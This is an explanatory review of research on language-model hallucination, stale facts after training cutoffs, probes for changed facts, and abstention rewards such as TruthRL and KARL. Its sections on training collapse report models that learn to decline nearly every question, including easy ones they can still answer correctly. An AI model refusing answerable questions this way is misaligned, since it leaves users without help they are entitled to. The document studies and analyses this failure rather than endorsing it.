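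Researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name unfamiliar to it. When the model was continuing a text about him, it wrote "Pickleball". As a chat assistant, it replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that appears to be active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Features for unfamiliar names increased this group's activity. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the group, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport.

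This arrangement fails when the model has learned to recognise a name but has not learned the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, an author of the study, it answered that it could not confidently name one. The known-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

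The same mechanism could allow outdated answers. PSG is a familiar name whether the question is about 2019 or 2026, so a check that responds to the name would allow an answer in both cases. It might also block a correct answer about an obscure club whose coach has not changed. This is an inference, because the study did not test facts that had changed.

The account of the mechanism is also incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

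Ferrando and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar signal by another method in *Do I Know This Entity?* They identified directions in a model's activations that distinguish names it recognises from names it does not. Changing the activations along these directions could make a chat model decline questions about known names or invent details about unknown ones. They found the directions using the base model, which suggests that pretraining creates the signal and fine-tuning connects it to abstention. If so, training that rewards "I don't know" could use a signal that already exists.

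But a model can recognise a name without having a true answer. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's internal states mainly show whether it is recalling something it learned. They distinguish hallucinations with no basis in the model's knowledge from those driven by misleading associations, and report that the latter closely resemble correct recall. Outdated answers probably do too, since they repeat associations that were once correct.

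### A probe for changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues claim that models nevertheless carry a separate signal for facts that have changed. Their 3,511 questions cover 1,342 facts about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company in a given year between 2010 and 2026. They count a fact as changed for a model if the person in the role, or the company's owner, in that year took over after the model's training cutoff.

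They looked for the signal with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer as the model begins its answer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list w, adds the results and a constant b, and uses σ to convert the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model, so that questions about changed facts receive high scores. Elbadry and colleagues held back a fifth of the facts for testing.

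They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen question about a changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen question about an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score that perfectly separates the two kinds of question gives 1.

A probe could score well on this measure using only the year in the question, since a fact can count as changed only if the question concerns a date after the cutoff. The researchers therefore trained and tested only on years at least one year after the cutoff. This lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average and gave the following results.

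| Model | Cutoff | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | September 2022 | 0.95 | 0.93–0.97 |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 0.93 | 0.90–0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | 0.93 | 0.90–0.96 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | June 2024 | 0.85 | 0.78–0.92 |
| Gemma-2-9B | June 2024 | 0.83 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | June 2024 | 0.84 | 0.78–0.91 |

Methods designed to detect uncertainty or incorrect answers averaged between 0.49 and 0.57 across the six models. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that such methods cannot detect changed facts "by construction", although one of them reached 0.75 on Gemma-2-2B. The comparison also puts these methods at a disadvantage. It tests whether they separate changed facts from unchanged ones, but these small models were usually wrong about both, so doubt was justified in both groups and could not distinguish them. Across all years, Llama 2 answered 279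 questions about unchanged facts correctly and more than 1,700 incorrectly.

The researchers' figures show that uncertainty helps a little in telling correct answers from outdated ones, the distinction a user would care more about. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options. Entropy averaged 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for outdated answers like "Tuchel", which name someone who had left before the cutoff, and 2.93 for invented answers. About 31% of the outdated answers were more confident than the median correct answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if confidence carried no information. Still, a filter set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the outdated answers, so uncertainty alone would be a poor way to decide when to search.

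The researchers also argue that the probe's direction is independent of those for correctness and uncertainty, because the three are nearly at right angles. This is weak evidence, since even directions picked at random in a space of thousands of activations are nearly at right angles. The directions for correctness and uncertainty were also nearly at right angles to each other, although the two probes' scores were clearly correlated. A simpler direction, drawn from the average activations for unchanged facts to those for changed ones, overlapped with the uncertainty direction in every model, with a cosine of 0.60 in one of them (1 would mean the same direction).

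A separate probe distinguished outdated answers like "Tuchel" from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.995. That would be useful to a chatbot's operator, but some samples were tiny; Qwen, for example, gave only 18 such outdated answers.

### The same question to two models

Elbadry and colleagues compared pairs of models with different cutoffs to check that the probe responds to the model's knowledge and not just to the question. They used facts that changed between the two cutoffs. For example, PSG changed coach between the cutoffs of Llama 2 and Mistral. Both models received the same prompt, and each had its own probe. Across twelve pairs, the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score from its probe in 97.5% to 99.8% of cases.

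The researchers take this to rule out every property of the question as an explanation. But each probe had learned from labels based on its own model's cutoff, so the same fact could count as changed for one probe and unchanged for the other.

The probes had probably also been trained on some of the questions used to compare Llama 2 and Qwen. The comparison used 985 questions, but a held-out fifth of the dataset would contain only about 700, and the paper does not describe retraining the probes without the facts in the comparison. If the probes had been trained on many of those facts, that would help explain why they did even better here than on unseen ones. Repeating the comparison with only unseen facts would show whether this overlap improved their results.

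### What could the probe be reading?

Llama 2's parameters stopped changing before 2026, so they cannot contain information about who took over a post after training ended. The probe may instead detect a learned pattern that some posts change hands more often than others. Football coaches change jobs more often than companies change owners, for example, and a probe could use this difference without any information about the particular coach or company.

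In a hypothetical test, half of the questions concern coaches, 90% of whom have changed, and half concern owners, 10% of whom have changed. A probe that gives every coach a high score and every owner a low one would have an AUROC of 0.90, even though it cannot distinguish the coaches who have changed from those who have not. A model can learn that some kinds of facts change more often than others, as Dhingra and colleagues' experiments with dated text showed. Separate results for each type of question would show how much of the signal comes from this difference, but Elbadry and colleagues do not report them.

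Not having learned of a change could also play a part. Mistral's training text could include Luis Enrique's appointment, while Llama 2's main training text could not, so the same question may produce different activations in the two models. But this difference cannot explain how a probe separates changed from unchanged facts within a single model. If one coach left in 2023 and another stayed, training text that ends in 2022 contains neither the departure nor the decision to stay.

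Training text sometimes contains hints that a fact will soon be out of date. Tom Wolf's second term as governor of Pennsylvania was due to end in January 2023, and the state does not allow a third in a row. A model trained on text up to September 2022 could have learned that he would soon leave, but not who would win the election. Contracts and planned retirements provide similar hints.

Elbadry and colleagues suggest that the signal reflects competition between possible holders of a post. They took the direction that separates outdated answers from correct ones on questions about heads of government, and pushed the models' activations strongly along it. This made the outdated name less likely to be chosen in all five models tested, but the effect on the current holder's name was uneven. In Llama 2, the current name's score before conversion to a probability rose by only 0.03, while the outdated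 name's score fell by 3.50. Pushing also lowered the scores of invented names, and of correct ones in some models, so the direction does not represent outdatedness alone. A post whose holder changes often has more past holders to compete, which would fit the expectation account.

This direction appears to have little influence on the models' answers, even though an outside probe can read it. Removing it changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2. In the three other models tested, removing it changed at most 16% of the answers in any category.

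### From a probe to a search

A system could search whenever the probe's score is high. Elbadry and colleagues say that this gives accuracy comparable to searching when the model is uncertain, with fewer searches, but the first version of their paper contains no results for such a test.

A model's expectation that a fact has changed would be enough to trigger a search. If its training text ends in 2022 and someone asks in 2026 who coaches PSG, a search is sensible even if the coach is still the same. But if the probe detects only this expectation, a developer could estimate it from the type of question and the time since the cutoff, without looking inside the model. To show that the probe adds something, researchers would need to compare it with a classifier given only the question and the cutoff date, testing both on unseen facts of the same type.

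The probe would also miss many outdated answers, because it gives low scores when the correct fact dates from before the cutoff, even if the model names an earlier holder. It should therefore flag "Wolf" as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 but not "Toshiba" as the owner of Dynabook, because Sharp had bought the company years before the cutoff. In five of the six models, answers naming a holder from the wrong period were more common when the correct fact predated the cutoff than when it came later, though these counts include questions about past years.

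Training a probe also requires examples of facts that changed after the model's cutoff, and few exist when a model is newly released. The three models with the latest cutoff in the study, June 2024, had the lowest AUROCs and the widest intervals. The problem would be worse for a model released two or three months after its training text ends.

All six models were small, and Elbadry and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for the largest models. No other group appears to have replicated it. Cheang and colleagues found that internal states mainly reflect recall, which is a reason for caution. Their finding does not directly contradict the probe result, because they did not separate facts that had changed from other facts.

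## Does rewarding "I don't know" reduce the errors?

If a model can internally distinguish its doubtful answers from its sound ones, training can reward it for acting on the difference. The simplest scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Answering then raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A test with a 50% confidence target sets the same threshold, but in training the penalty also changes the model's parameters.

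Rewarding "I don't know" cut wrong answers by more than half in several experiments. In others, the model learned to decline nearly every question, including ones it could answer.

### How the rewards change a model

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation, which compares several answers to the same question. Each answer i gets an advantage:

advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

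Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model responds to a question four times, twice with a wrong answer and twice with "I don't know". Each wrong answer gets a reward of −1 and each "I don't know" gets 0, so the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the wrong answers an advantage of −1 and the abstentions +1, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. If the grader instead gave −1 to everything except a correct answer, all four rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the question.

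| Group of four answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if abstaining | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wrong, two abstentions | – | +1 | −1 |
| One correct, two wrong, one abstention | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Two correct, one wrong, one abstention | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| Four abstentions | – | 0 | – |

Training encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group and discourages it when correct answers are in the majority. In the last row, the rewards no longer differ, so learning stops. The model no longer produces the correct answer that would earn a higher reward, even if it could.

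### Fewer wrong answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the three-way reward to train two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each, and prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. The table shows Llama's results on CRAG's test questions when it could read the pages.

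| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

R-Tuning is an older method that uses examples to teach a model to abstain. In this version, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question, replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" if all 256 were wrong, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting data.

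Compared with the two-way reward, treating abstention separately in the three-way reward led to 3.7 fewer correct answers and about 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Both rewards raised accuracy above the untrained model's, probably because the models learned to use the web pages better. Without the pages, the three-way reward lowered Llama's accuracy from 40.1% to 38.7% and its wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3%.

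The model also abstained on suitable questions. On a subset that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the versions trained by ordinary fine-tuning and with the two-way reward were wrong nearly every time. The three-way model also abstained in other subjects, but not excessively. On school mathematics problems, it answered 84.6% correctly and rarely abstained, while the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of them, although the original model could solve most.

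Wei and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, using pairs that ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer for questions the model could not answer. This left the error rate on CRAG almost unchanged, at 43.7%. Repeating the process with fresh pairs lowered it to 29.5% after three rounds, but a fourth round raised it again. The pairs in each round come from an earlier version of the model, whereas training with the three-way reward uses the model's current answers.

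The gains were smaller for a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose wrong answers on CRAG fell from 26.4% to 17.3%. The result also depended on the grader, another language model. When a simple rule-based program did the grading instead, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. Such a program may reject correct answers because of their wording and so count almost every attempt as an error.

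### When a model stops answering

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that the three-way reward could cause a similar collapse even with a language model as the grader. They trained the same two models on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, without any documents. Early in training, abstentions rose rapidly and accuracy fell. With 64 questions in each training batch, Llama soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

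They traced this to the mix of groups early in training. Groups with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common of those that could affect abstention. Each of these groups pushes the model towards "I don't know", as in the first row of the table of advantages. The model therefore learns to abstain before it has had much chance to learn which questions it can answer.

The remedy has two parts. The first is a reward that depends on the whole group of answers to a question. If at least one answer is correct, correct answers earn +1, and errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and errors earn −1. The second part delays the pressure to abstain. In the first stage of training, half the questions use a two-way reward, which produces no update when a group has no correct answer. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward.

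The delay seems to matter more than the new reward. In a group with only errors and abstentions, rewards of −1 and +1 give the same advantages as −1 and 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. When the new reward was used alone from the start, Llama abstained on 50.0% of questions, close to the 53.6% under the ordinary three-way reward. When the first stage used only the two-way reward, the model stopped producing "I don't know" altogether, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

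| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama, three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | +23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | +26.0 |
| Qwen, untrained | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, three-way reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | +6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | +2.1 |

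Gao and colleagues conclude that their method, KARL, offers a better balance, and it does on their own combined measure. It preserves correct answers much better than the plain three-way reward, but it also allows more wrong ones. If each wrong answer subtracts one point, as in the last column, KARL scores higher than the plain reward for Llama and lower for Qwen. If each subtracts three points, the plain reward scores higher for both.

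Small changes in the reward for saying "I don't know" can greatly change how often a model says it. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two models on medical multiple-choice questions and varied the reward for abstaining. At a reward of 0, the 2-billion-parameter Granite model abstained on 78% of the test questions, and at 0.3 it abstained on all of them. At the same rewards, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 16% and 41%. The test had only about 100 questions, but the gap between the models is too wide to be due to chance. On mathematics problems, by contrast, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning alone had almost no abstentions to reward.

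*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) relates the collapse to the size of the penalty for errors. Its experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved 70.1% of a sample of school mathematics problems when it answered. At that accuracy, answering everything breaks even when the penalty is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34 points per error. After training with a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on at most 3% of problems, while with four times that penalty it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. With a penalty 25% above the break-even point, the model still answered 94% of problems after 100 training steps.

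### Why the collapse is hard to reverse

An analysis from August 2026 sets out when such a collapse should be expected. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, describe the choice between answering and abstaining by a single number v. The model answers with probability σ(v), where σ is the logistic function used in the reward model's loss. For a single question, training changes v in proportion to

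σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

In this equation, m is the expected score for answering, v₀ is the value of v before training, and β sets the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The factor in front multiplies both the reward and the penalty, and it shrinks as the model stops answering. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. The reward is then about 250 times weaker, and so is the penalty, which developers often expect to hold a model near its original behaviour.

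This alone would not make a model decline easy questions. If each question had its own v, training would eventually settle on roughly the right choice for each. The collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- Questions share a limited internal estimate of whether to answer, so that losses on hard questions also lower v for easy ones.
- Abstaining is a choice the model makes during training.

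Within the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of these conditions prevents it. In one of their simulations, a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, gaining 1 point for each correct answer and losing 4.5 for each wrong one. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, answering everything scores −1.475 per question, answering only the easy ones scores 0.225, and abstaining on everything scores 0. Training moved the model away from the large loss until it answered nothing. Its average reward rose towards zero throughout, so a developer tracking the reward would have seen steady improvement.

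The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. They tracked the probability that the model would answer each of 500 easy questions. The median probability fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the facts. When they repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%.

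A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, also stopped answering within ten steps, but began again after about 6,000 more. This was a single run, and few developers would wait that long.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose a group of four contains three abstentions and one wrong answer, with a penalty of λ. The mean reward is −λ/4 and the standard deviation is √3·λ/4, so the wrong answer's advantage is −√3, or −1.73, whatever λ is. A lone correct answer gets +1.73. Once answers have become rare, a penalty of 9 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1. Training then pushes the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, even if the developer chose the penalty of 9 to set a 90% threshold.

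Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1, so this last problem did not affect them. Che and colleagues suggest that the first condition may not have held either, since web pages make more questions answerable. Consistent with this, Llama was right slightly more often than wrong before training when it was given web pages. Without them it was wrong more often than right, yet it still answered more than half the questions after training. The conditions indicate a risk, but they don't predict how often a particular model will decline to answer.

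### Rewarding confidence instead

Che and colleagues propose that the model should answer every question during training and report its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. Its score is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term makes honesty the best policy. If the model is right 30% of the time, it earns the highest average score by reporting 0.3. Abstention happens only in use, when the software withholds answers whose confidence falls below a chosen target. Because the model always answers in training, it cannot settle into silence, and a developer can change the target later without retraining.

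The first term is necessary because rewarding accurate confidence alone would encourage deliberate errors. If α is 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, but one that is always wrong and reports 0 scores 1. With α at 2, the value in the experiments, the first model scores 1.39 and the second still scores 1. Che and colleagues prove that any α above 1 makes greater accuracy worthwhile at every level of confidence.

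On the mixture that had caused the collapse, this method increased the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model would answer from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. However, the method used a linear probe to read confidence from the model's activations rather than its own words, so the experiments don't show whether a model can learn to state its confidence as reliably in text.

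### AA-Omniscience and current models

These experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The most useful public evidence on the leading models comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test that penalizes errors. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer without search and are told to respond only if they are confident.

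Another language model marks each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. The main score is the percentage of correct responses minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. A model that always abstains scores 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models at launch.

The test also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

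The hallucination rate is the share of responses that are wrong answers, out of all responses that are not correct. It is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. At launch, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore failed to answer 61% of the questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 81% of those, or about 49% of all questions. Its score was 39 − 49, or about −10.

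Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, with an accuracy of 16%. By the same calculation, it got about 22% of the questions wrong and scored about −6. Haiku abstained much more often than GPT-5, but the answers it gave were about as likely to be wrong (about 58% compared with 56%, leaving aside partly correct responses).

Scores have since risen considerably. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current edition from the company behind the test, listed these leaders:

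| Measure | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 with an accuracy of 68%, so it answered about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate but was not among the top three by score, so it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

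The 2025 and 2026 scores are not comparable. Artificial Analysis points out that version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. This change can't explain the rise in the best score from 4.8 at launch to 54, but it does mean that the difference doesn't measure the improvement.

A score also doesn't show how a developer trained a model. A low hallucination rate could come from three-way rewards, fine-tuning on examples of abstention, or some other method. Learning more facts can also raise a model's score. The leaders' results show that a model can combine wide knowledge with few wrong answers, but not that rewarding "I don't know" achieved this.

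### Do the gains extend to changed facts?

No published study appears to have tested whether three-way rewards reduce stale answers. AA-Omniscience is little help because most of its questions have fixed answers. At launch, fewer than 2% of them concerned information that first became available in 2025. CRAG includes questions whose answers can change, such as how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. Wei and colleagues stated in their prompts when each question was asked, but they did not report separate results for questions whose answers can change.

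Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *TIAR*. They trained models on CRAG and evaluated them on a collection of abstention tests. The collection's "stale" category uses FreshQA, the set of questions with regularly updated answers. After training with the three-way reward, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 75.7% of the FreshQA questions it should have declined, compared with 66.1% after R-Tuning. For Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning did slightly better, at 84.2% against 82.5%.

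These figures don't settle whether rewarding "I don't know" reduces the errors. Pan and colleagues give no results for the untrained models, so the effect of training is unknown, and they ran each method only once. Their measure also doesn't distinguish outdated answers from invented ones.

*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) studies whether models can answer questions about time from a supplied text and abstain when the text contains no valid answer. Reinforcement learning helped a small model outperform GPT-4o at this, though the skill transferred poorly to other subjects. Detecting that a text lacks an answer is also a different task from detecting that a fact learned in training may be out of date.

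Rewarding "I don't know" will probably reduce outdated answers less than invented ones. Group-based training can reinforce an abstention only if the model produces one. Asked who coaches an obscure club, a model may give several different names and sometimes "I don't know". Asked who coaches PSG, a model whose training text ended in 2022 may answer "Galtier" every time. All its answers then score −1, so the advantages are zero and the model keeps its outdated answer. If a model abstains in 30% of attempts, a group of eight has a 94% chance of including at least one abstention. If it abstains in 2%, the chance is only 15%. If the answer key is also outdated, an abstention would score lower than "Galtier".

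Total errors can therefore fall while the number of stale answers barely changes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about changed facts and gets 20 right, with 40 stale answers and 40 invented ones. After training, it abstains on 30 of the questions where it had invented an answer but on only 4 where its answer was stale. Its errors fall from 80 to 46, a good result by any of the measures above, but 36 of the remaining errors are stale answers, compared with 40 before.

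Training could target the problem directly by asking about facts that changed after the model's cutoff, with today's date in the prompt and a current answer key. The model can rarely know the new answer, so abstaining would usually earn the highest reward. But if the training set contained only such questions, answering everything would lose points, which would meet the first condition for collapse. Developers would therefore need to mix in questions about facts that are still true. To test this training, they could ask about other changed facts before and after it, using dated lists of officeholders to count outdated and invented answers separately.
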